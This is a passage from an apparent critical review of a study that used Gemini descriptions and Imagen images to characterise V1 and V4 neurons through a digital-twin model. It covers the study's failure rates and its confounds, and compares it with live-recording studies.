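Nearly half of the V1 neurons reached the lowest 1% of responses, but about 40% didn't reach even the lowest 10%, so most of the failures were not near misses.

Lad and colleagues suggest that many things may suppress a V1 neuron, and that one description can't cover them all. This is plausible, since Karantzas and colleagues found that suppressing images in V1 could differ from exciting ones in angle, spacing, phase or texture. But a description needs to name only one thing that suppresses the neuron, so variety alone doesn't explain why the generated images failed.

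The researchers also suggest that Imagen draws fine patterns inexactly. They add that an inexact drawing may still suppress a neuron, because a broad range of images does so, but would miss the narrow range that excites it. That would make suppression easier to achieve than excitation, but the opposite happened. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether the captions, the description or the image generator is at fault.

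Some successful descriptions were also incomplete. The description of the V4 neuron that responds to eye-like shapes named the right feature, but the images generated from it didn't show the full range of background colours that the neuron tolerates.

### Evidence from live neurons

All the success rates were measured on the twin. A correlation of 0.4, the minimum for including a neuron, means the twin accounts for only 16% of the variation in that neuron's average responses. A description could therefore predict the twin perfectly and still be wrong about the neuron.

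The twin, Gemini and Imagen also learned from similar photographs. Lad and colleagues warn that all three may easily handle features common in ImageNet, which would raise the success rate without revealing anything about the monkey. A second model could partly test this. Karantzas and colleagues used one model to find each V4 neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images, choosing some from 200,000 computer-rendered scenes and synthesising others. They then confirmed these images with another model that had a different design and had learned only from the recordings. Running Imagen's pictures through that second model would take little compute, but Lad and colleagues don't report doing so.

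Three studies compared models of this kind with recordings from live neurons, though none tested a text description. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues looked up the recorded responses to the test photographs that the twin ranked highest and lowest. For neurons with a skewness below 2, the highest-ranked photograph generally produced a strong response and the lowest-ranked a response below the resting rate. For the other neurons, the twin identified the highest responses well but not the lowest.

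In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the pixels of an image until the model predicted the strongest possible response from a neuron, then showed the image to the monkey on the same day while recording from that neuron. Across 55 V4 neurons in one monkey, these images produced stronger responses than either the best of 5,000 photographs or images made for other neurons. The predicted and recorded responses had an average correlation of 0.61. The experiment tested only images designed to excite neurons, and only the neurons whose responses the model predicted best.

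Gondur and colleagues also tested suppression. They used their own models of V4 neurons to choose the most exciting and most suppressing of 500,000 photographs, then recorded the real neurons' responses to them. For a typical neuron, the median response to the exciting photographs was higher than the responses to 98.5% of random photographs, and the median response to the suppressing ones was higher than only 5.5%. The neurons also fired less in response to the suppressing photographs than to a blank grey screen.

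However, suppressing images that Gondur and colleagues synthesised by adjusting pixels worked less well on live neurons than suppressing photographs did. Imagen's pictures look more like photographs, so they may not have this problem, but this finding is a reason to be more cautious about the suppressing results than the exciting ones. Lad and colleagues call live testing an essential next step. They could follow Willeke and colleagues' procedure, but show the monkey Imagen's pictures instead of the synthesised images.
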